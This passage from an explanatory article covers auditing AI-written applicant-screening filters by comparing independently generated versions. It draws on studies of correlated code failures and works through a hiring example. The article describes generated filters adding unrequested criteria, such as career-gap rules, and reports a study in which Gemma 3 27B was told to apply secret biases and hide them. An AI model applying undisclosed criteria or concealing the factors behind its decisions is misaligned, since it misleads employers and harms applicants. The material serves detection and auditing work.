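Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. They consider this strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

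Much of that gain comes from the one version with 10,469 failures. Without it, single versions average 173 failures, and the published counts imply an average of about 123 for groups of three. Voting is good at correcting the errors of one very poor program, because the other two in the group outvote it, but it did much less to correct the circle mistake.

The 18 versions that failed on the same 419 inputs show why comparison does better than majority voting. In 31% of the groups, at least two of the three versions were among these 18, so the vote was wrong on all 419 inputs. All three were among them in only 5% of the groups. Of the groups with at least one of the 18, 94% also had a version that was right on those inputs, so a reviewer examining disagreements could have found the mistake.

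Ron and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the study can't show whether a second run of the same configuration would have helped as much. A model that used the circumcircle might use the smallest circle on its next attempt. Some of the differences between agents may therefore be random variation that repeated sampling would also produce. The experiment also covers only one specification, which has been public for decades.

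### Other languages and human programmers

In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit from changing the programming language. They had 14 models write programs for three contest problems in C, C++, Java and Pascal, and compared these programs with ones people had written years earlier. For each kind of pair, they divided the average failure rate of a single program by the rate at which the two programs failed together. A higher ratio means the failures overlap less.

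On a problem about number sequences, pairs of one C++ and one Java program had a ratio of about 44,000, while pairs drawn from all the models' programs regardless of language had a ratio of about 4,800. But these figures come from pools filtered until programs failed an average of one test in 20,000. If such programs failed independently, the ratio would be 20,000, so the C++ and Java pairs failed together less often than independent programs would. Almeida and colleagues warn that estimates for such reliable pools can depend on a single remaining type of fault.

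The result may also differ from Ron and colleagues' because the mistakes are of different kinds. Contest programs can fail because they run too slowly, which depends partly on the programming language, whereas a wrong idea about circles produces the same mistake in any language.

Filters could contain both kinds of mistake. A career-gap rule would work the same way in Python as in SQL, but the two languages handle missing values differently. The SQL condition "years of experience is at least 3" leaves out anyone with a blank field. In Python, comparing an empty value with 3 may stop the program with an error or, with a common data-analysis library, return false. A filter that rejects people when "years less than 3" is true would then let the blank records through. Generating the filter in a second language could therefore expose the blank-field problem but leave a deliberate, unrequested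 rule hidden.

Raising the temperature also reduced the overlap in failures on two of the problems. At the highest setting, 1.5, a second generated program failed in 28% of the cases where the first one failed on one problem, and 21% on the other. But higher temperatures produced more programs that did not work at all.

Temperature made hardly any difference on the third problem, which asks for the prime factors of factorials. The second program failed on about 87% of the first one's failures. Only 12% of the usable programs from the commercial models passed every test, compared with 74% of those written by people. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models got the exact output format wrong. Pairing a generated program with a human one raised the ratio from about 1.15 to 8.2.

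People are not always the better source of variety. On the number-sequence problem, human programs failed about 43% of the time on a large group of tests that the commercial models nearly always passed, and pairing a model's program with a human one gave a ratio of only 2.3. A human-written version helps when people and models have difficulty with different inputs, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

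### Different algorithms, same criteria

Another approach is to ask one model for deliberately different programs. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) measured how many different algorithms 24 models used on 1,000 programming problems, using the *Vendi score*, which estimates the effective number of distinct items in a set. The score is 1 if all the programs are the same and equals the number of programs if they are all completely different.

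| Source of the correct programs | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Most varied single model, sampled repeatedly | 4.84 |
| All 24 models together | 6.69 |
| One model, asked each time for a different solution | 8.83 |
| Three models, each asked for different solutions | 9.53 |
| Human programmers | 14.27 |

The number of programs affects the score, so not every row is directly comparable. Still, asking one model for something different each time produced more variety than combining 24 models. Adding two more models that received deliberately varied prompts raised the score only slightly. When left to choose between two approaches, models tended to pick the one more popular among people.

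The same ranking may not apply to hidden criteria. Jangra and Muresan counted only correct programs, so their score measures different ways to reach the right answer. One filter might check applicants in a loop and another might use a database query, yet both could reject anyone with a career gap. They would count as two algorithms even though they produced the same shortlist.

A reviewer could instead ask for a filter that still follows the instruction but interprets it differently from the earlier ones, for example in how it reads "relevant experience" or "or equivalent". This might find readings that ordinary sampling misses. But the model might also invent a criterion just to be different, and the reviewer would then learn nothing about the original filter from the disagreement.

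### What to vary first

These studies measure wrong answers, program failures and algorithms, while the studies of generated decision code measure criteria directly. Putting the two kinds of evidence together suggests the following order for varying filters written by AI:

1. **Model.** This has the broadest support. Josef Chen's correlations suggest that another model reveals far more mistakes than another sample from the same one. Choosing a different company is not enough, because leading models share many errors, so a pool should also include a model of a different type or ability.
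2. **Prompt.** Evidence about criteria is more direct here but less consistent. Asking GPT-4o which attributes it needed before showing it the data greatly changed its use of sex and race, but hardly changed its use of age to predict income. Any rewording must keep the original specification intact.
3. **Programming language.** Almeida and colleagues found large gains and Ron and colleagues found little. Changing the language is most likely to expose differences in how filters handle dates, numbers and blank fields.
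4. **Random seed.** Sampling again is cheap and can reveal a rule that a model adds only occasionally. It should supplement the other changes, since most of a model's mistakes recur.
5. **Agent software.** Nobody in these studies ran the same models through several agents and compared their failures, so its separate effect is unknown.

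## Running the comparison on screening filters, and what it cannot see

Researchers have tried many steps of the comparison on other kinds of program. The table shows nine steps applied to the five-filter example. "Published" means someone has used the step on separately written programs or on screening criteria. "Adapted" means a published method needs changes before it suits applicant records. A "proposal" is an untested suggestion.

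| Step | In the five-filter example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the specification and the data | One text, one copy of the 1,000 records | Published |
| 2. Write the versions in separate sessions | Filters A to E | Published |
| 3. Output a verdict on each criterion | Experience, SQL, education | Published, except for the verdict "can't tell" |
| 4. Tabulate decisions and group identical versions | A, B and E together, C alone, D alone | Published |
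| 5. Fit a small decision tree | Two questions isolate all 60 disagreement records | Proposal |
| 6. Shrink each difference to two records | Career gaps of 12 and 13 months | Adapted |
| 7. Trace the difference to a line of code | The gap rule in C, the list of qualifications in D | Adapted |
| 8. Sort by cause | One hidden criterion, one ambiguity | Adapted |
| 9. Amend the specification and rerun | The employer rules on gaps and bootcamps | Published |

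### Writing the versions

All versions need the same instruction, word for word, and the same copy of the applicant table. They also need the same date, because a filter that counts time in a current job up to today will produce a different result next month.

The agents can work from a description of the columns and a few invented rows, so that the real applicants don't influence which conditions they add. But an agent that never sees the real file can't notice the 30 blank fields, so it makes sense to show the file to one or two of them.

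Each version needs a new session and an empty folder, so that the model can't copy a faulty function from an earlier version. The evidence on shared errors favours changing the model first and the prompt second.

The employer's existing filter belongs in the pool too, unchanged. The procedure asks for extra output when new versions are generated, and that request may change what a model writes. A model that has to report missing information may account for blank fields it would otherwise have missed. Such a version is useful in the pool, but it isn't a fair sample of what the original instruction produces.

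### A verdict on each criterion

In the repeat of the 1986 experiment, every program output its result for each of the fifteen conditions, so Ron and colleagues could assign failures to a condition before looking for the faulty code. Besides the circle mistake, they found versions that did not check whether a condition applied to the data. Forgetting that a field can be blank is a similar mistake.

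In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) had models judge records directly and give a separate verdict on each criterion. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, screened 1,726 papers for literature reviews. Ordinary code then combined each model's verdicts using a fixed formula, such as requiring a paper to meet every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criteria. This was only slightly less accurate than also asking the model for an overall decision.

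For the data analysts, the formula would be "accept if experience, SQL and education all pass". If an applicant had four years' experience, SQL, a degree and an 18-month career gap, Filter C would report three passes and then reject the applicant. That contradiction would expose the gap rule without a comparison to the other filters, so this check would work even if all five applied the rule.

C could also count the gap against the applicant under "relevant experience". The verdict on experience would then match the decision, and only comparing it with another filter's verdict on experience would show the difference.

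Filters could return a third verdict, "can't tell", when a record is missing information. If the experience field is blank, for example, the filter could pass the applicant to a person instead of rejecting them.

### From sixty records to two lines of code

The next step is to write each record's decisions as a row of five letters, so that "YYNYY" means only C rejects. Only five patterns occur in the example. Filters that make the same decision on every record form a group. A, B and E form one such group, but they might still differ on applicants who aren't in the file. A language model can read their code and search for applicants on whom they differ.

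A crash should count as a separate outcome. Allamanis and Yin treat all crashes as equal when they compare programs, which is sensible for their purpose. But if the script running a filter skips any record that crashes it, that applicant never reaches the shortlist and nobody sees an error.

A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions about the columns. Software chooses each question to separate two kinds of record as cleanly as possible, here the 60 disagreement records and the 340 applicants whom all five filters accept. It should ignore unanimous rejections, because the filters reject an applicant who doesn't know SQL with or without a career gap.

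The first question would be whether the applicant's longest gap exceeds 12 months. The filters disagree on all 40 applicants for whom the answer is yes, and on 20 of the other 360. A second question, whether the highest qualification is a bootcamp, picks out those 20. The reviewer now has two possible hidden criteria to examine instead of 60 files.

The columns the tree selects are only possible criteria, because it selects whichever column separates the records best. If everyone with a long gap happened to live in one city, it might select the city instead of the gap. It can also misplace a threshold. If nobody had a gap of 13 or 14 months, it might put the dividing line at 13.5.

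A tester can find the cause of a disagreement by shrinking the difference between two applicant records. Regehr and colleagues describe an older method, by Zeller and Hildebrandt, which reduces the difference between a failing test and a chosen template instead of reducing the test itself. For filter C, the failing test is an applicant whom A accepts and C rejects, and the template is one whom both accept. The tester copies the template's values into the first record, a few fields at a time, and keeps each change if A still accepts the record and C still rejects it. Eventually the records differ only in the career gap. The tester then tries values in between until the gap is 12 months in one record and 13 in the other.

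Each record must continue to describe an applicant who could exist, just as a reduced C program must remain valid. If the gap column contains 13 months but the job dates leave no gap, a filter that uses the column and one that uses the dates will give different results for an impossible applicant.

The tester then runs C on both records and logs which lines execute. The two runs first differ at the gap condition. For D, one record lists a degree and the other a bootcamp certificate. Both runs execute the same lines, but the last line returns different results, so the reviewer looks at the list of accepted qualifications.

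Sorted by cause, the gap rule is a hidden criterion, and the bootcamp question is an ambiguity for the employer to settle.

### Changing the specification

Suppose the employer decides that bootcamps count and career gaps don't matter. Both decisions go into the specification, and the agents write five new filters from it. The pairs of records from the first round are worth keeping as tests. Allamanis and Yin similarly suggest combining all the inputs that separated earlier versions of a program into one test for later versions.

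Rewording the criteria more clearly probably has limited effects beyond the points the new wording settles. Huotala and colleagues rewrote the criteria of seven literature reviews, which they chose partly because the models disagreed about them. They spelled out abbreviations, split compound criteria, turned negative statements into positive ones and looked up definitions of vague terms. They also removed criteria that a title and abstract can't settle, such as the year of publication. The models then missed slightly fewer relevant papers, but Huotala and colleagues call the overall effect modest.

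If the new filters follow the amended specification, all five accept the same 400 applicants and no disagreement records remain. But the 30 applicants with a blank field are still rejected.

### How likely a hidden criterion is to show

If each of $N$ versions independently contains a given criterion with probability $p$, the pool is mixed unless all of them contain it or none does. As with wrong decisions on a single record, the chance of a mixture is

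$$P(\text{mixed pool}) = 1-p^N-(1-p)^N.$$

| Versions | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.39 |

The columns for 0.1 and 0.9 are identical, but when the comparison shows no difference, usually no version contains the criterion at 0.1, while every version contains it at 0.9.

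An employer mostly cares about the filter already in use. If that filter contains a hidden criterion, comparison fails only when the other $N-1$ versions contain it too. The chance of exposing the criterion is therefore $1-p^{N-1}$, where $p$ is the chance that any one version contains it. With five versions, this is 0.9999 for $p=0.1$, 0.34 for $p=0.9$ and 0.04 for $p=0.99$. Comparison will therefore almost certainly expose a criterion that the model rarely includes, but will probably miss one that it includes nearly every time.

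When the versions come from different models, each has its own probability $p_i$, and the formula becomes

$$P(\text{mixed pool}) = 1-\prod_i p_i-\prod_i(1-p_i).$$

In a pool of five versions from a model with $p=0.99$, replacing one with a version from a model with $p=0.5$ raises the chance of a mixed pool from 0.05 to 0.52. Reaching 0.52 with the first model alone would take 73 versions.

These figures are optimistic because $p$ varies from one request to another. The formula is concave in $p$, so applying it to the average $p$ gives a result at least as high as applying it to each request and averaging the results. In Huang and colleagues' repeated runs, GPT-4-turbo used age in 52% of its functions, so the formula predicts that 94% of requests would produce a mixture in five runs. Only 66% did. For gender, the prediction is 87% and the observed share was 67%.

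A mixed pool also needs a record that triggers the criterion. If the criterion changes the decision for a share $q$ of applicants, at least one of $M$ applicants will trigger it with probability $1-(1-q)^M$. The chance that the criterion actually produces a disagreement is then

$$\left[1-p^N-(1-p)^N\right]\left[1-(1-q)^M\right].$$

The gap rule affects 4% of applicants, so with 1,000 applicants the second factor is practically 1. For a rule that affects one applicant in 1,000, the second factor is 0.63, and five versions with $p=0.5$ would expose the rule only 59% of the time. Invented records can make up for missing real ones, but they don't change $p$.

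### Where shared criteria come from

Screening models can agree closely even when they miss many relevant papers. Huotala and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, and found an average of 0.83. Yet the nine models that screened their full set of 34,528 papers missed, on average, 49% of the relevant papers in a review. Some of those papers may have been impossible to judge from the title and abstract. Still, Huotala and colleagues are right to call high agreement ambiguous, since it can mean that the models are reliable or that they make the same mistakes.

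Training data is one likely source of shared criteria in filters. GPT-4o and Gemini both used age in nearly every function they wrote to predict income, presumably because both had learned to associate the two. Adding a filter written by another company's model doesn't help much to expose criteria shared for this reason.

The specification can mislead every author in the same way. For example, "at least three years of relevant experience" reads like a test on a number, with no indication that the number may be missing. In the medical workshop, the wording of one clause led four teams to depart from its author's meaning in the same way.

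The available columns also affect which rules a filter contains. A column called `longest_gap_months` makes a gap rule likely. A column called `years_experience` makes it less likely that anyone will work out experience from the job history, which is what the 30 applicants needed.

Library defaults are the least visible source, because the criterion is in code that the filter's author didn't write. In pandas, a widely used Python library for tables, a blank in an ordinary column of numbers becomes a special value called NaN ("not a number"). Any test of whether NaN is greater than, less than or equal to a number gives false. The outcome therefore depends on which way round the author wrote the condition:

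```
df[df["years"] >= 3]       # leaves out applicants with a blank
df[~(df["years"] < 3)]     # keeps applicants with a blank
```

It also depends on how the column stores its numbers and on the language:

| Condition | pandas, ordinary numbers | pandas, nullable integers | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if years are at least 3 | Blank rejected | Blank rejected | Blank rejected |
| Keep unless years are below 3 | Blank accepted | Blank rejected | Blank rejected |

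Only one of the six combinations accepts a blank, and authors working from the phrase "at least three years" will tend to use the form that never does. Rewriting a filter in SQL would therefore expose the problem only if the pandas version used the other, less natural form. Filters A to E also reject blanks, but they do so by converting them to zero.

Other pandas defaults can remove people before any condition runs. When pandas reads a text file, it treats "NA" as a blank, although NA is also the country code for Namibia. When it joins two tables, it keeps only matching rows, so an applicant with no entry in the job-history table is dropped and gets no verdict. The tabulation should therefore start from the original list of applicants and count anyone missing from a filter's output as rejected.

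### A reference filter

A reference filter will differ from generated versions that agree with each other only if its author thinks of something the models missed. To make that more likely, the author can write three test records for each column the specification refers to: one just inside the limit, one just outside it and one with the field blank. Writing the blank record makes the author decide how to handle missing values before the filter runs on real people. Ron and colleagues similarly tested their reference program on the known boundary cases of the fifteen conditions.

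A filter can disagree with the reference filter without being faulty, as the ambiguous angle condition in the launch program showed. If whoever writes the reference filter decides alone that bootcamps don't count, the comparison will report 25 acceptances as wrongful when they may not be.

### Planting criteria to measure detection

A tester can find out how well the procedure works by adding a known hidden criterion to one version and checking whether the reviewer finds it. Arcuschin and colleagues tested their search for unstated factors in models' decisions this way. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain applicants and not to mention it. Their system detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and got the direction right every time.

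Suppose a tester plants 20 criteria, one at a time, and the reviewer finds 18. The detection rate is 90%, although with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If the reviewer also finds nine criteria that nobody planted, a reasonable guess is that the versions contained about ten such criteria.

That guess assumes that natural criteria are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful because testers can plant only criteria they can think of. Planting a rule in one version also measures only how well the tree, the shrinking and the reviewer work once the versions disagree, so it can't show how often real models all write the same rule.

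### Changing one field at a time

Changing one field of a record and rerunning the same filter can reveal criteria that all versions share, because the test doesn't require a second version. A filter normally gives the same answer each time it runs on the same record, so a single changed decision shows that the field matters.

To find the other problem, the tester would blank one field at a time for each of the 400 accepted applicants and look for decisions that change. With ten fields, this takes 4,000 runs per filter, which a computer finishes in seconds. All five filters would reject applicants once their years of experience were blank, even though their job histories still showed enough years. Some changed decisions are legitimate. Blanking the skills field should change the decision if nothing else in the record shows that the applicant knows SQL.

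An even simpler check is to log which columns each filter reads. The log would reveal every filter that, like C, reads `longest_gap_months`, a column the specification gives no reason to use. It would miss a gap rule that uses the job dates, because a filter has a good reason to read those. It would also miss the problems with blank fields and bootcamps, which arise in columns the filter is supposed to use.

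### Letting a model propose the criteria

Changing attributes in an application reveals only the criteria the tester thinks to test. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the choice of attributes. Their system sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity, shows a language model three from each group without the decisions, and has it propose attributes that might matter. For each attribute, the system writes paired applications, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes it, and gives both to the model under test. It reports the attribute if significantly more decisions change in one direction than in the other and the tested model rarely cites the attribute in its written reasoning.

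The search found influences that earlier studies of the same data had not looked for. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. Two Gemma models favoured loan applications in formal English.

The search would be simpler on filter code and in one respect stronger, because it would count every changed decision. The original statistical test compares the changes in each direction, so it can miss an attribute that helps as many applicants as it hurts. The system would also check whether the specification mentions the attribute, instead of checking the model's reasoning. The check on reasoning caused all six misses in the planted-bias test because it wrongly counted ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the bias.

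Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't test an attribute the model never proposes. We can learn little about that weakness from the 85% detection rate, because none of the misses came from it. If the model were given 30 random applications from the hiring example, there would be a 40% chance that none came from a qualified applicant with a blank field. Even if one did, the model might overlook the blank for the same reason that five other models did when they wrote the filters. People can add their own proposals to the list, and "a field is blank" should always be on it.

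### Reading what every version rejected

The remaining remedy is for a person to read some of the files that all the versions rejected. There are 600 of these in the example, and 30 of the rejections are wrong, or one in 20. The chance that 50 random checks miss all 30 is about $0.95^{50}$, or 0.08. (It is 0.07 if the reviewer never draws the same file twice.)

Checking 50 files will therefore probably find the problem, but finding no errors doesn't rule it out. The error rate among the rejections could still be almost 6%, or about 35 of the 600 people rejected, which is more than the 30 who were actually wrongly rejected.

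Reviewers can learn more from the same number of files by choosing them less randomly. The verdicts can guide that choice, because an applicant who failed on experience alone is more worth reviewing than one who failed on everything. So is anyone with a blank in a column that the filters use. Suppose 60 of the 600 had such a blank, including the 30 who were wrongly rejected. Ten random checks among those 60 would miss all 30 less than once in 1,000 tries.

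This is the only remedy that doesn't require someone to have thought of the criterion beforehand, but a reader who shares the criterion won't notice it. For example, a recruiter who considers a two-year career gap disqualifying will see nothing wrong with rejecting an applicant who has one.

### Filters that score and then cut

Many filters score every record and accept the top 50, or however many the employer wants to interview, instead of applying pass-or-fail conditions. Versions of such a filter can differ in how they score each criterion and in how they combine the scores.

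Changing only how a filter combines its scores can change most of the list. In *MetaCurate*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026; not the team that measured correlated errors) studied filters that choose training examples for coding models. They took a handwritten filter with six criteria, kept every criterion score fixed and combined the scores in five plausible ways. The top-50 lists had, on average, between 19.7 and 40.9 examples in common, depending on the pair of methods.

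Two lists of 50 with 40.9 names in common produce about 18 disagreement records, and two with 19.7 in common produce about 61. If the filter was choosing from the 200 examples on which the team checked its criteria, two random lists would share 12.5 names on average. In that case, the overlap between the least similar pair of methods was not far from chance, even though both methods started from identical scores.

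An instruction to "pick the 50 strongest candidates" doesn't specify how much experience is worth compared with education, so most of this disagreement comes from ambiguity, which could easily mask a hidden criterion. To separate the two, a tester can apply one combining rule to every version's criterion scores and compare the lists again. Any remaining differences come from the scores. The tester can then ask the employer separately which combining rule to use.

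Kim and colleagues also found that two of the six criteria hardly affected the ranking, because nearly every example got the same score on them. One criterion asked how the example related to a reference solution, but the scoring model never received the reference solutions and was instructed to give zero when they were missing. Giving everyone zero doesn't change the ranking, but giving zero only to applicants who left a field blank moves them down the list. If every version of the filter does this, the lists will agree and the comparison won't reveal the penalty.

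When changing one field at a time, the tester has to check for changes in the score as well as the decision, because a five-point penalty for a career gap won't change the decision for an applicant who is 20 points above the cutoff. The tester should also keep the original cutoff throughout the test, because an applicant whose higher score puts them on a fixed-length list pushes someone else off.
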